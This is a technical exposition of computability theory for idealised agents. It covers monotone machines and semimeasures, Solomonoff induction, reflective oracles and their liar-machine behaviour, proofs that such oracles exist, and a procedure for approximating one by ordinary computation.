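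A single simulation gives one sample of the opponent's behaviour, not its probabilities. If a player's best action depends on whether the opponent plays heads more than 60% of the time, the player needs many samples, and the regress returns. Suppose each copy halts at once with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs two simulations. Each copy starts 1.9 more on average. The probability s that the whole process halts is the smaller solution of s = 0.05 + 0.95s², which is 1/19, so the process runs forever with probability 18/19.

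The same thing happens in a three-player game if each program simulates both of the others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids this by letting programs control the random numbers their simulations receive. All the programs read one shared random sequence. Each counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and acts at once if the count is zero. Otherwise it simulates the players with some numbers removed from the front of the sequence, so their counts are lower. If the first count is 7, no chain of simulations can be more than 7 levels deep, however much the simulations branch.

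Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs with shared randomness can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the other players could limit it to. They also prove that without shared randomness, these programs cannot achieve everything that programs comparing source code can.

All these programs rely on their opponents to halt. If an opponent's program loops, any program that simulates it loops too, and coin flips give no general way to detect this in advance.

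## Write-once output and endless interaction

The probabilistic machines described so far print one symbol and halt. A world that runs forever has to keep producing percepts, and the agent acts on each one as it arrives. If the machine could change percept 3 at step 10, after the agent had responded to it, the history would contain a response to a percept that no longer appears in it. So for every n, there must be a finite time after which the first n symbols never change, and the agent must be able to tell when that time has come. Write-once output meets both requirements because every symbol is final as soon as the machine writes it.

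### Monotone machines

The standard machine of this kind is the monotone Turing machine. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) defines it as a machine with one input tape, one output tape and at least one work tape, all holding only 0s and 1s. The input head only reads and the output head only writes, and both move only to the right. On the work tapes the machine can move both ways and overwrite symbols, so it can revise intermediate results as often as necessary before writing a bit to the output. It is called monotone because reading more input can only lengthen its output.

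Suppose that endless fair coin flips fill the input tape, and let λ_T(x) be the probability that the output of machine T begins with x. A minimal program for x is a finite input string p such that T has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x. A run finishes writing x at most once, so no run has two minimal programs for x, and the probabilities add up:

λ_T(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over the minimal programs for x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p. Any output that begins with x0 or x1 also begins with x, and no output begins with both x0 and x1. Therefore λ_T(x) ≥ λ_T(x0) + λ_T(x1), which makes λ_T a semimeasure. The difference between the two sides is the probability that T writes x and then nothing more.

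For example, a machine that may stall after writing two bits could work as follows. It reads one coin flip, and if the flip is 0, it writes 0s forever. If the first flip is 1, it reads a second. If the second flip is 0, the machine writes 00 and then loops without writing anything else. If the second flip is 1, the machine copies all later flips to its output.

| Output begins with | Minimal programs | Probability |
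|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 10, 110 | 7/8 |
| 00 | 0, 10, 1100 | 13/16 |
| 000 | 0, 11000 | 17/32 |
| 001 | 11001 | 1/32 |

The strings 000 and 001 together have probability 9/16, which is 1/4 less than the probability of 00. The missing 1/4 is the chance that the flips begin with 10, which makes the machine stall. After the output 00, the next bit is 0 with probability 17/26 and 1 with probability 1/26, and with probability 8/26 there is no next bit. An observer cannot in general tell that the machine has stalled, because from outside it looks the same as one that is still computing. Leike notes that one can also treat a semimeasure as an ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite strings together. In the example, the missing 1/4 is then the probability of the finite string 00.

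As with machines that print one symbol, the probabilities λ_T(x) are lower semicomputable. Conversely, *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) states that every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine, except possibly for its value on the empty string, to which a machine always gives probability 1.

A machine sometimes has to write output that it cannot change later, before it has finished a calculation. Suppose a world contains a hidden quantity, such as the bias of a coin, drawn from a continuous range. A machine that first drew all the digits of this quantity would never write anything. Troiani and Murfet's machine alternates between drawing a few digits and writing some output. It cannot correct the early output, which used a rougher value, but Troiani and Murfet choose the precision so that the error in the logarithm of the probability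 at step t is at most 1/t². These errors sum to at most π²/6, so the probability of any output, however long, is within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact value.

### One choice of hypothesis for an endless sequence

Monotone machines also avoid the problem that arises when a universal machine picks a new hypothesis for every symbol. A universal monotone machine reads the code of some machine T from its input, stores it on a work tape, and runs T on the rest of the input. The probability of a sequence therefore includes the small chance of picking T only once, however long the sequence is.

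When this universal machine receives coin flips as input, its output has the distribution that Solomonoff originally proposed. Earlier work had shown that this distribution and the weighted mixture M dominate each other. Wood and colleagues proved that the two constructions produce exactly the same class of distributions, apart from the value on the empty string.

They also proved that M loses some probability after every string. For any program that writes at least n bits, there is a slightly longer program that runs it and stops after n bits. So after a string of length n, the output ends with probability at least c · 2^(−K(n)), where c is a positive constant and K(n) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting description of n. K(n) grows roughly like the logarithm of n, so this bound falls slowly as n increases.

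*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that keeping only the programs that write forever, to avoid this loss, makes the mixture harder to compute. For some universal machines, it is not even limit computable. The proof uses programs that work through an endless list of searches and write another 0 each time a search succeeds. Such a program writes forever only if every search succeeds. A halting oracle can determine whether any one search succeeds but not, in general, whether all of them do.

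Rescaling M's predictions so that they add up to 1 is easier, and the result is still limit computable. In the example above, rescaling would change 17/26 and 1/26 to 17/18 and 1/18. This gives a proper prediction for the next bit, but only if we assume that there is a next bit.

### Machines that may edit their output

Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), studied machines that can change what they have already written. A program on such a machine describes an infinite string if each finite prefix of the output eventually stops changing, even if nobody knows when.

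A machine that can edit its output can describe worlds that no monotone machine can produce. In Schmidhuber's example, a universe contains noise that looks random, but the nth noise bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 otherwise. An editing machine can write 0 for every program, run them all in parallel, and change a program's 0 to 1 if it halts. Each bit changes at most once. A monotone machine that wrote the same noise would solve the halting problem.

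Editing the output can also make descriptions much shorter. Let Ω be the probability that a universal machine halts when its input consists of coin flips. A monotone machine needs a program of about n bits to write the first n bits of Ω, while a machine that can edit its output needs only on the order of log n bits, enough to specify n. The editing machine can keep raising its estimate of Ω as it finds more programs that halt.

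Restricted editing is enough for both these tasks. Schmidhuber's "enumerable output machines" may change their output only to a string that comes later in alphabetical order. Each prefix of the output therefore eventually stops changing, since there are only finitely many strings of length n and the first n bits can only move forward through them. Machines with unrestricted editing can describe some strings far more briefly still, but their output may keep changing forever.

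Schmidhuber proved that even an editing machine cannot always determine, in the limit, whether another one settles. Suppose some editing machine U could do this, changing its answer finitely often and ending with the right one. By the recursion theorem, there is an editing program D that runs U on D's own code. D keeps flipping its first output bit while U's current answer is "settles", and leaves its output alone while the answer is "never settles". U's final answer about D is therefore wrong in either case.

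Unrestricted editing also rules out a universal mixture of the kind Solomonoff used. Schmidhuber gives a proof by Hutter that no limit computable distribution over finite strings dominates all the others:

1. Suppose that P does. Divide the strings into consecutive blocks, with at least 2n strings in block n.
2. In block n, choose a string whose probability under P is at most twice the lowest in the block. Let another distribution Q give this string n times the probability that P gives it, and give the rest of the block nothing. Q then gives the block no more probability than P does, because the block has at least 2n strings.
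3. Q is also limit computable: as the estimates of P converge, one can make the choice in each block settle. But Q exceeds P by a factor of n on the chosen string in block n, so no single constant is enough for dominance.

The argument still holds if the totals are less than 1, as they can be with semimeasures. Enumerable output machines also avoid this problem, since Schmidhuber constructed a universal semimeasure for them.

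Even so, they make poor environments for an agent. In the universe with halting noise, a bit that is still 0 might change later or never, and the agent has to act in the meantime. This is not a problem for Schmidhuber, who aims to describe the entire history of a universe, including its observers. Only the final version of that history matters for his purpose, and there is no outside agent that needs percepts before the history is final.

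### Taking turns with an agent

We can turn a monotone machine into an environment by adding a second input tape for actions. This tape starts blank and fills up as the agent acts. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the natural rule that a monotone machine must wait for input to arrive when it tries to read a blank cell. The agent and the machine then take turns, with the agent acting first, as in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018).

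The percept at step t may depend only on actions up to and including aₜ. If a machine waited for a₂ before it wrote e₁, and the agent waited for e₁ before it chose a₂, the interaction would stop. Giving the machine the agent's future actions would not help. If e₁ were meant to display the agent's next action, a₂, an agent that always did the opposite of what it saw would make any display wrong.

Researchers write ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) for the probability that environment ν returns percepts e₁…eₜ if the agent takes actions a₁…aₜ. The double bar shows that the actions are inputs, to which ν assigns no probability. Leike and Hutter call ν chronological if appending later actions does not change the probability of the earlier percepts. Because the machine may stall, the probabilities of all the sequences with one more percept, for any given next action, may add up to less than the probability of the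 percepts so far.

These numbers do not form a distribution over histories, because they can sum to more than 1. In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, each percept repeats the action before it. With two possible actions, there are 2ᵗ action sequences of length t, and the environment returns the matching percepts for each with probability 1, so the total over all histories of length t is 2ᵗ. Multiplying by the policy's action probabilities brings the total to 1.

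Interaction also determines how much a program should write. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the paper that introduced AIXI, Hutter points out that a program for predicting a sequence qualifies if its output begins with the observed string, even if it then writes more. An interactive program can return exactly t percepts because it can count the actions it has received.

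If actions and percepts share a tape, a machine must be able to distinguish them. Wyeth and colleagues require an encoding that the machine can split in only one way, such as one that uses a fixed number of symbols for each action and each percept.

### Reading the whole history and writing one symbol

The forum post *Multibit reflective oracles* used machines with write-once output and an oracle that answered questions about whole strings of output. Papers since 2015 have used a simpler arrangement, in which the oracle only has to answer questions about single symbols. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give a probabilistic machine the history x₁…xₜ₋₁ as input and have it output only the next symbol. By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the product of these next-symbol probabilities.

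The sequence is still write-once, because each run can only add a symbol to the history, but no single run has to last forever. One can also start the machine from a history that has not happened, which helps an agent compare possible actions.

A next-symbol machine, however, has no private memory from one symbol to the next. Suppose a world contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, and it picks one at random to flip forever. A monotone machine can pick a coin at the start and record the choice on a work tape. A next-symbol machine has to infer the coin from the earlier flips. After one head, for example, it should output heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Both machines produce the same distribution over sequences.

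Wyeth and colleagues prove that calculation can replace memory in this way for every estimable distribution ν. The machine estimates ν(xa)/ν(x) for each symbol a and draws the next symbol with those probabilities. If ν(x) is 0, the calculation may never end, but then the history x has no chance of occurring. The two kinds of machine are therefore interchangeable for worlds with computable probabilities.

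It does make a difference for lower semicomputable semimeasures. Every semimeasure that a next-symbol machine produces is lower semicomputable, because one can approximate each factor in the chain rule from below and multiply the estimates. The converse is false. One counterexample is a monotone machine that uses coin flips to pick a program n, giving every program positive probability, and then flips one more coin. On heads, it writes a label for n (n ones and a zero) followed by endless 0s. On tails, it runs n, and if n halts, it writes the same label followed by endless 1s.

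The label for n is always followed by 0 if n never halts, but only half the time if n halts. A next-symbol machine with the same distribution would have to read the label and then output 0 with probability 1 or 1/2 accordingly. By the sampling theorem, a program can approximate that probability from below. Running n while waiting for the estimate to pass 1/2 would then solve the halting problem, because either n halts or the estimate passes 1/2, which proves that n never halts. So no such next-symbol machine exists. The monotone machine never has to decide whether n halts, because the runs that wait for n forever never write a label.

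Solomonoff's M is itself outside the next-symbol class. Leike and Hutter prove this by supposing that a program could approximate M's next-symbol probabilities from below:

1. Build a semimeasure ν that makes M's predictions at odd positions and repeats the previous bit with certainty at even positions. Under the supposition, ν is lower semicomputable, so M dominates it with some constant c > 0.
2. Take any sequence in which every even bit repeats the one before it. M and ν agree at the odd positions, so the ratio of M to ν is the product of the probabilities that M gives to the repeated bits. This product can never fall below c.
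3. But for some such sequence the product shrinks to zero, which is the same failure that Wyeth and Hutter found in their variant of AIXI. This is a contradiction.

Leike and colleagues accept the smaller class because their later proofs need next-symbol probabilities that can be approximated from below. To construct a reflective oracle step by step, they run each machine for a limited time and use the probabilities found so far as lower bounds. If a lower bound exceeds the threshold in a question to the oracle, the true probability does too. Estimates of M's predictions can fall as well as rise, so they would not justify a firm answer at any finite step.

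The restriction means that, without an oracle, M dominates every semimeasure in the next-symbol class but does not belong to it. Wyeth and Hutter point out that machines with a reflective oracle, by contrast, can compute the conditional probabilities of actions and percepts directly, so converting between a distribution over histories and an environment becomes trivial.

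## Reflective oracles and how they answer questions about themselves

Reflective oracles have two ways to deal with machines that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. They answer questions about the probability of an output rather than the output itself, and they may answer at random when that probability exactly equals the threshold in the question.

### Queries and permitted answers

A query to a reflective oracle consists of a probabilistic machine T, an input string x and a threshold p between 0 and 1. The question is roughly whether T, when run on x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. T may consult the same oracle, so the correct answer can depend on how the oracle itself behaves. Fallenstein and colleagues left out x in 2015 because a machine's program can already contain its input. Leike and colleagues added it in 2016 to supply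 the history to their next-symbol machines.

Let O(T, x, p) be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Let λ(1) and λ(0) be the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0 when it runs on x with this oracle. These depend both on T's coin flips and on any random answers from the oracle. Leike and colleagues call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If λ(1) > p, then O(T, x, p) = 1.
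- If λ(0) > 1 − p, then O(T, x, p) = 0.

If T always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle must answer 1 at every threshold below 0.7 and 0 at every threshold above it. At exactly 0.7, neither condition applies, so the oracle may answer 1 with any probability.

A choice of answer probabilities for all queries determines how every machine behaves, and the conditions require only that the answers be correct about that behaviour. The conditions do not describe a method for finding such answers.

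An oracle that reported exact probabilities could not be consistent. A machine could query the oracle for its own probability of outputting 1, then output 0 if the reported number was at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Its true probability would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the report would always be false. An oracle that only compares probabilities with thresholds can avoid this by answering randomly when the probability equals the threshold, the one case where a definite answer would cause a contradiction.

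### The liar machine

Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the liar paradox. The liar machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. The recursion theorem lets the machine include its own source code in the query.

Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. The liar machine outputs 1 when the answer is 0, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. There are three cases:

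- If a is below 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 1, so a would have to be 1.
- If a is above 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability below 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 0, so a would have to be 0.
- If a is exactly 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1/2, which equals the threshold. The oracle may then answer in any way, including 1 half the time.

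Only the third case is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin toss. The same reasoning applies to a liar machine with a different threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.1, and the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.9.

The oracle answers at random only at that one threshold. If another machine asks whether the original liar machine outputs 1 with probability above 0.49, the answer is always 1, and at 0.51 it is always 0. Other machines can therefore predict the liar machine's probabilities to any precision, but nothing can predict the outcome of a particular run.

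The conditions sometimes allow more than one answer. Suppose a machine asks the same question about itself but outputs the answer unchanged. The probability that it outputs 1 can then be 0, 1/2 or 1 without contradiction. There is therefore more than one reflective oracle, and they can give different answers about how the same machine behaves.

### Why repeated queries get independent answers

Fallenstein and colleagues assume that every call to the oracle is a separate random event, even if two calls make the same query. One number per query then describes the oracle completely.

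The assumption that the oracle's answers are independent affects how likely each answer must be. Suppose a machine queries the oracle twice about whether the machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1. With independent answers, the machine outputs 0 with probability a², and consistency requires a² = 1/2, so a is about 0.71. If the second call repeated the first answer, a would have to be 1/2.

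While researchers were still working out the definition, they disagreed about whether the oracle's answers to a repeated query should be independent. One proposal treated the oracle as a large game with one player for each query, where the player's strategy would supply the answer. Each player makes only one choice, so a program that repeated a query would have to get the same answer.

The objection to this proposal used Matching Pennies. Suppose the matcher chooses its action with a single oracle call. The mismatcher makes the same call, works out from the answer what the matcher will do, and plays the opposite. If both calls return the same answer, the mismatcher wins every game. The matcher could win half of them by tossing its own coin, so using the oracle would no longer be its best way to play.

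The reply was that the oracle needs to repeat its answers only within one run of one program, and the two players are separate programs. This answers the objection if each player runs on its own. But the aim was to model agents as ordinary parts of a world, and a program that simulates the whole world includes both players in a single run.

The 2015 paper kept the answers to repeated questions independent. To preserve the connection with games, it added extra players who must use the same strategy as the original player but randomise separately. Independence is only a minor inconvenience for programs, because a program that needs a consistent answer can store the first one it receives. Kusum uses this technique in a proof about machines that consult a predictor. The machine saves each approximate probability and reuses it if the same request comes up again.

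### Completing machines that may never halt

If T can run forever, λ(0) and λ(1) may sum to less than 1, which leaves a range of thresholds at which neither condition applies. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 at thresholds below 0.3 and 0 at thresholds above 0.5, but the conditions allow any answer in between.

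A stricter definition requires a single cut-off q for each machine and input, with λ(1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − λ(0). The oracle answers 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above it, and may randomise only at q. Wyeth and colleagues call this a step reflective oracle, because the answer drops from 1 to 0 in one step as the threshold rises.

Such an oracle answers every machine's queries about T as if T output 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. These two probabilities are the completion of T on that input. In the example, q can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5. If q is 0.38, then 0.08 of the missing 0.2 goes to output 1 and 0.12 goes to output 0. An output's probability in the completion is never lower than its true probability, and the two are equal if T halts with probability 1.

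For a machine that always loops, the cut-off q can be anything from 0 to 1. Two such machines might have cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.9, although they behave identically. Wyeth and colleagues therefore treat completion as a property of the machine's program, not of its output probabilities.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* objects to this arbitrariness. A predictor that averages over all completed machines also includes the probability reassigned by the oracle, and this part of its forecast does not depend on how simple the machines are.

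### Finding the cut-off by binary search

A machine with access to the oracle can find q by repeatedly asking about the midpoint of the range where q might lie. For q = 0.38, the search begins as follows:

| Threshold | Oracle's answer | Remaining range for q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | 0 | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 0.40625 | 0 | 0.375 to 0.40625 |

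Each answer halves the range, so ten queries determine q to within about 0.001. The search uses T's source code but never runs T, so it finishes even if T would loop. Any machine with the oracle can therefore estimate the completed probabilities.

The search's estimates still converge to q if one of the thresholds equals q. If q is 0.375, for example, the third answer is random. If that answer is 1, all later answers are 0 and the range shrinks down towards 0.375. If it is 0, all later answers are 1 and the range shrinks up towards 0.375.

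However, no finite number of answers can establish that q is exactly 0.375, so a machine cannot work out its own probability exactly and then contradict it.

With a small change, the search outputs 1 with probability exactly q. The program flips a coin alongside each query, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The first time the coin differs from the oracle's answer, the program outputs the oracle's answer and halts.

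This works because the oracle's answers are the binary digits of q, while the coin flips are the binary digits of a random number r. The first digit where they differ shows which number is larger, and the program outputs 1 exactly when r is less than q. The program stops in each round with probability 1/2, so it makes two queries on average. It halts with probability 1 even if T almost never halts.

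### Why reflective oracles exist

The definition is circular because the oracle's answers determine how machines behave, which in turn determines which answers are correct. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that at least one oracle satisfies the definition, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also a standard way to prove that games have Nash equilibria.

For any oracle O, let f(O) be the set of all oracles that answer correctly about machines that consult O. An oracle O is reflective exactly when it belongs to f(O), which makes it a fixed point of f.

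If the liar machine's query were the only one, an oracle would be a single number a between 0 and 1. The map f would send a to 1 if a < 1/2, to 0 if a > 1/2, and to the whole range from 0 to 1 if a = 1/2. Its graph consists of two horizontal lines joined by a vertical one, and the vertical line crosses the diagonal at a = 1/2. If f took only a single value at 1/2, such as 0, the vertical line would disappear and there would be no fixed point.

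With all queries included, an oracle is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each query. Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to such infinite-dimensional spaces in 1952. In this setting, the theorem guarantees a fixed point if three conditions hold:

1. The set of oracles is convex and compact. It is convex because the average of two such lists is another such list. Compactness means here that every infinite sequence of oracles has a subsequence that converges on every query. This holds because the numbers are bounded and there are only countably many queries.
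2. Each set f(O) is closed, convex and not empty. For each query, the machine's behaviour with O requires the answer 1, requires the answer 0 or allows anything. It is therefore always possible to choose a correct answer, and averages and limits of correct answers are also correct.
3. The map f has a closed graph. Suppose oracles O₁, O₂, … converge to O, and oracles O′₁, O′₂, … that answer correctly about them converge to O′. Then O′ must answer correctly about O.

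The third condition is the hardest to check. Suppose first that a machine halts with probability 1 when it uses O. After enough steps, the chance that it is still running is negligible, and in those steps it can make only finitely many different queries. If Oₙ is close enough to O on those queries, the machine behaves almost identically with either oracle. So if λ(1) exceeds p with O, it also exceeds p with Oₙ for all large enough n. For those n, O′ₙ answers 1, so the limit O′ does too.

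This argument fails for machines that may loop, because a tiny change in the oracle can greatly change their behaviour. Suppose a machine asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, repeats the query until it gets the answer 0, and then outputs 1. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1. If a is 0.999, the machine eventually gets a 0, so it outputs 1 with probability 1. If a is exactly 1, the machine loops forever.

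We can't require the oracle to answer 0 whenever λ(1) is below p, because then no value of a would be consistent for this machine. If a were less than 1, the machine would certainly output 1, so the oracle would always have to answer 1. If a were 1, the machine would never output 1, so the oracle would always have to answer 0.

The actual definition avoids this because it requires the answer 0 only when λ(0) exceeds 1 − p. When a is 1, the machine outputs nothing, so neither condition applies and a = 1 is consistent. Every reflective oracle therefore answers "yes" to this query, even though the machine never produces output. For machines that may loop, such answers are not evidence about what the machine will do.

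To prove that cut-offs exist for all machines, Fallenstein and colleagues add a second list of numbers, which gives each machine M a value v(M) between 0 and 1. They treat the current contents of a machine's tapes as part of its description, so each step of computation turns one machine into another. The two lists must satisfy these rules:

- If M halts with output 1, then v(M) = 1. If it halts with output 0, then v(M) = 0.
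- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, then v(M) = v(N).
- If M flips a fair coin and becomes N or N′, then v(M) is the average of v(N) and v(N′).
- If M makes a query that the oracle answers 1 with probability a, then v(M) = a · v(N₁) + (1 − a) · v(N₀), where N₁ and N₀ are what M becomes after each answer.
- If someone asks about M at threshold p, the oracle answers 1 when v(M) > p and 0 when v(M) < p.

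Each rule for v covers only one step of the machine and uses just a few additions and multiplications, so the rules still hold in the limit, whether or not the machine ever halts. This restores the closed graph, and by Kakutani's theorem there are then two lists that together satisfy all the rules.

We still need to show that v(M) lies in the permitted range. For every t, v(M) is at least the probability that M has output 1 within t steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M has output 0 within t steps. This is true at t = 0 because v(M) lies between 0 and 1, and the rules ensure that if it is true for t, it is also true for t + 1. As t increases, the two bounds approach λ(1) and 1 − λ(0), so v(M) is a valid cut-off.

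The rules also show that the arbitrary part of a completion comes from machines that loop. If a machine L loops by returning to the same state, its rule only requires that v(L) = v(L), which is true of any number. For a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise becomes L, the rules give v = 0.3 + 0.2 · v(L), which can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5.

Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the stronger result that one can fix the oracle's answers to some queries in advance, in any way, and still find answers to the remaining queries that satisfy the conditions. Wyeth and colleagues apply this to a machine that never halts. Any answers that fit a single cut-off are correct for such a machine, so one can choose a cut-off for each history to match any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one. Every distribution therefore belongs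 to the reflective class of some reflective oracle, but no single oracle covers them all, because there are countably many machines and uncountably many distributions.

Kakutani's theorem proves that a fixed point exists without giving a way to find one. Leike and colleagues later gave a procedure that approximates a reflective oracle in the limit.

### How the definition developed

*Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) developed the idea before the 2015 paper, for sentences of set theory instead of machines. Its oracle receives two sentences that cannot both be true. It answers 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and may give either answer if neither is true. The sentences may refer to the oracle, but only if, when true, they would remain true after any sufficiently small change in its answer probabilities. Fallenstein took the idea of random answers from mixed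 strategies in game theory, and already used Kakutani's theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

In a comment on that post, Paul Christiano doubted that many people could follow it in this form, and described an earlier version for machines. He had discussed this version with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor the next month. Its oracle takes a machine and a number n, and returns a fraction, which may be random, within 1/n of the range from λ(1) to 1 − λ(0).

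Fallenstein then adopted machines, but at first the oracle gave useful answers only about machines that halt with probability 1 whatever oracle they use. It answered 0 for all others, which had the side effect of revealing which machines always halt. *Multibit reflective oracles*, from January 2015, removed the restriction. If a machine stops writing, the oracle answers as though further bits followed with some fixed, arbitrary probabilities. The queries about whole strings of output are convenient but add no power, since one can build a multi-bit oracle from a single-bit one.

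The 2015 paper returns to single bits. Its main text covers only machines that halt with probability 1. Its appendix extends the definition to all machines and proves that cut-offs exist. Leike and colleagues also cover all machines but do not require a single cut-off. Their oracle may randomise anywhere between λ(1) and 1 − λ(0), so in the earlier example it could answer "yes" at 0.45 and "no" at 0.35.

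Binary search can then end at different numbers on different runs, and Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as the average result. For instance, if the oracle tosses a fair coin at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, the search can end anywhere in that range, and the average result is about 0.44. Wyeth and colleagues say this looser definition slightly simplifies the procedure for approximating an oracle but is hard to extend to machines with more than two possible outputs.

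Agents often have more than two actions, so Wyeth and colleagues use cut-offs. Each query also names an output symbol, and the cut-offs for all symbols must sum to 1. Suppose a machine outputs a, b and c with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and loops with probability 0.4. Taken separately, the three cut-offs could be as high as 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to 1.8. The sum condition makes the oracle divide the looping probability of 0.4 among the three symbols, so that it is counted only once. With two symbols the condition is unnecessary, because the cut-off for 0 is 1 minus the cut-off for 1.

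Actions and percepts usually come from different sets of symbols. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle for both sets. Separate oracles would not work, since each would have to answer questions about machines that use the other. The single oracle completes each machine over the set of symbols named in the query. If a machine that should choose an action outputs a percept, the oracle reassigns the probability of that output as if the machine had looped.

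*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids arbitrary completion by using a different kind of oracle, which answers questions only about one mixture of all machines that use it. Each question is whether this mixture gives the next bit a probability above p after a given history. Probability lost to looping is not reassigned, so it does not affect the mixture.

One drawback is that, before writing each bit, a machine must compute, without using the oracle, a limit on how many queries it will make. Agents built this way can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, whereas agents with an ordinary reflective oracle can plan over an endless future. Each oracle of this restricted kind is also tied to one choice of prior weights, while a single ordinary reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors.

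All these definitions allow machines unlimited running time. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* considers an oracle for machines that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Limiting each machine's steps and counting any longer run as a time-out does not work, because a chain of machines can carry out a long calculation in short stages. Each machine performs one stage and then queries the oracle about the next machine. Every machine finishes on time, but a correct answer about the first one gives the result of the whole calculation, however long it is.

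## Approximating a reflective oracle by ordinary computation

Leike and colleagues gave a procedure for approximating a reflective oracle on an ordinary computer. It generates rough, finite approximations of an oracle, discards any that are already inconsistent, and refines the rest. The procedure runs forever, and its provisional answers converge to the oracle's, so at least one reflective oracle is limit computable.

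### Partial oracles and the finite check

There are only countably many queries, so a program can list them as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. A k-partial oracle assigns each of the first k queries a probability of answering 1, which must be a multiple of 2^(−k) between 0 and 1. When k = 3, the permitted probabilities are 0, 1/8, 1/4 and so on up to 1.

Each of the k queries can have 2^k + 1 values, so there are (2^k + 1)^k k-partial oracles: 3 for k = 1, 25 for k = 2, 729 for k = 3 and about 10³⁰ for k = 10. Leike and colleagues write that there are exactly two 1-partial oracles, but their definition gives three, since the value of q₁ can be 0, 1/2 or 1. The error does not affect the proof, which requires only that the number be finite.

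To test a k-partial oracle, a program runs the machines in the first k queries under three restrictions:

- A machine stops without output if it has not finished after k steps.
- It stops without output if it makes a query that is not among the first k.
- If it makes a query with value v, it receives the answer 1 with probability v − m and the answer 0 with probability 1 − v − m, where m = 2^(−k−1). Otherwise it stops without output. (If either expression is negative, the probability is 0.)

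These restrictions can only remove outputs, so if every value is within m of some real oracle's answer probability, the output probabilities in the test are lower bounds on the machine's output probabilities with that oracle. The partial oracle passes if it meets the usual two conditions with these lower bounds. For a query with threshold p, the value must be 1 if the machine outputs 1 with probability above p in the test, and 0 if the machine outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. The check is finite because a machine can make at most k coin flips and k queries in k steps.

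Suppose for illustration that the liar machine with threshold 1/2 can finish within three steps. At k = 3 the values are multiples of 1/8 and the margin m is 1/16:

| Value for the liar's query | Liar outputs 1 | Liar outputs 0 | Value required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/8 | 9/16 | 5/16 | 1 | fails |
| 1/2 | 7/16 | 7/16 | any | passes |
| 5/8 | 5/16 | 9/16 | 0 | fails |

Values further from 1/2 fail in the same way. A real liar machine needs more than three steps, since it must at least write out its own source code. Until k is large enough for it to finish, it outputs nothing in the test, so every value for its query passes.

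### Searching with backtracking

A (k+1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial oracle if no old value changes by more than one step of the finer grid. For example, a value of 1/2 on the grid of eighths can become 7/16, 1/2 or 9/16 on the grid of sixteenths. The added query may have any value on the finer grid.

The search starts from a 1-partial oracle that passes the test and keeps moving to an extension that passes. If no extension passes, it backtracks. It never runs out of alternatives, because rounding the answer probabilities of any reflective oracle to the nearest grid values, first for k = 1, then for k = 2, and so on, gives a sequence of partial oracles that each extend the one before and pass the test. They pass because a machine that exceeds a threshold in the test also exceeds it with the reflective oracle. The reflective oracle's answer probability is then 0 or 1, which rounding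 does not change.

Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, but this step assumes that a reflective oracle exists, a result they take from the fixed-point proof. The search therefore approximates an oracle without independently proving that one exists.

There are finitely many partial oracles at each level k, and the search abandons one only after every line of extensions from it has failed. The search therefore changes its choice at each level only finitely many times. But a partial oracle may survive a million further levels before it fails, and the search provides no way to tell which ones will never fail.

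Along the path on which the search settles, a value at level k can later move by at most 2^(−k−1) + 2^(−k−2) + … = 2^(−k), so every value converges. To see that the limit is reflective, suppose that a machine with the limiting oracle outputs 1 with probability above p. As k grows, the test allows more steps and more queries with a smaller margin, so the probability in the test approaches the true one and eventually exceeds p. From then on only the value 1 passes, so the limit is 1. The argument for output 0 is the same.

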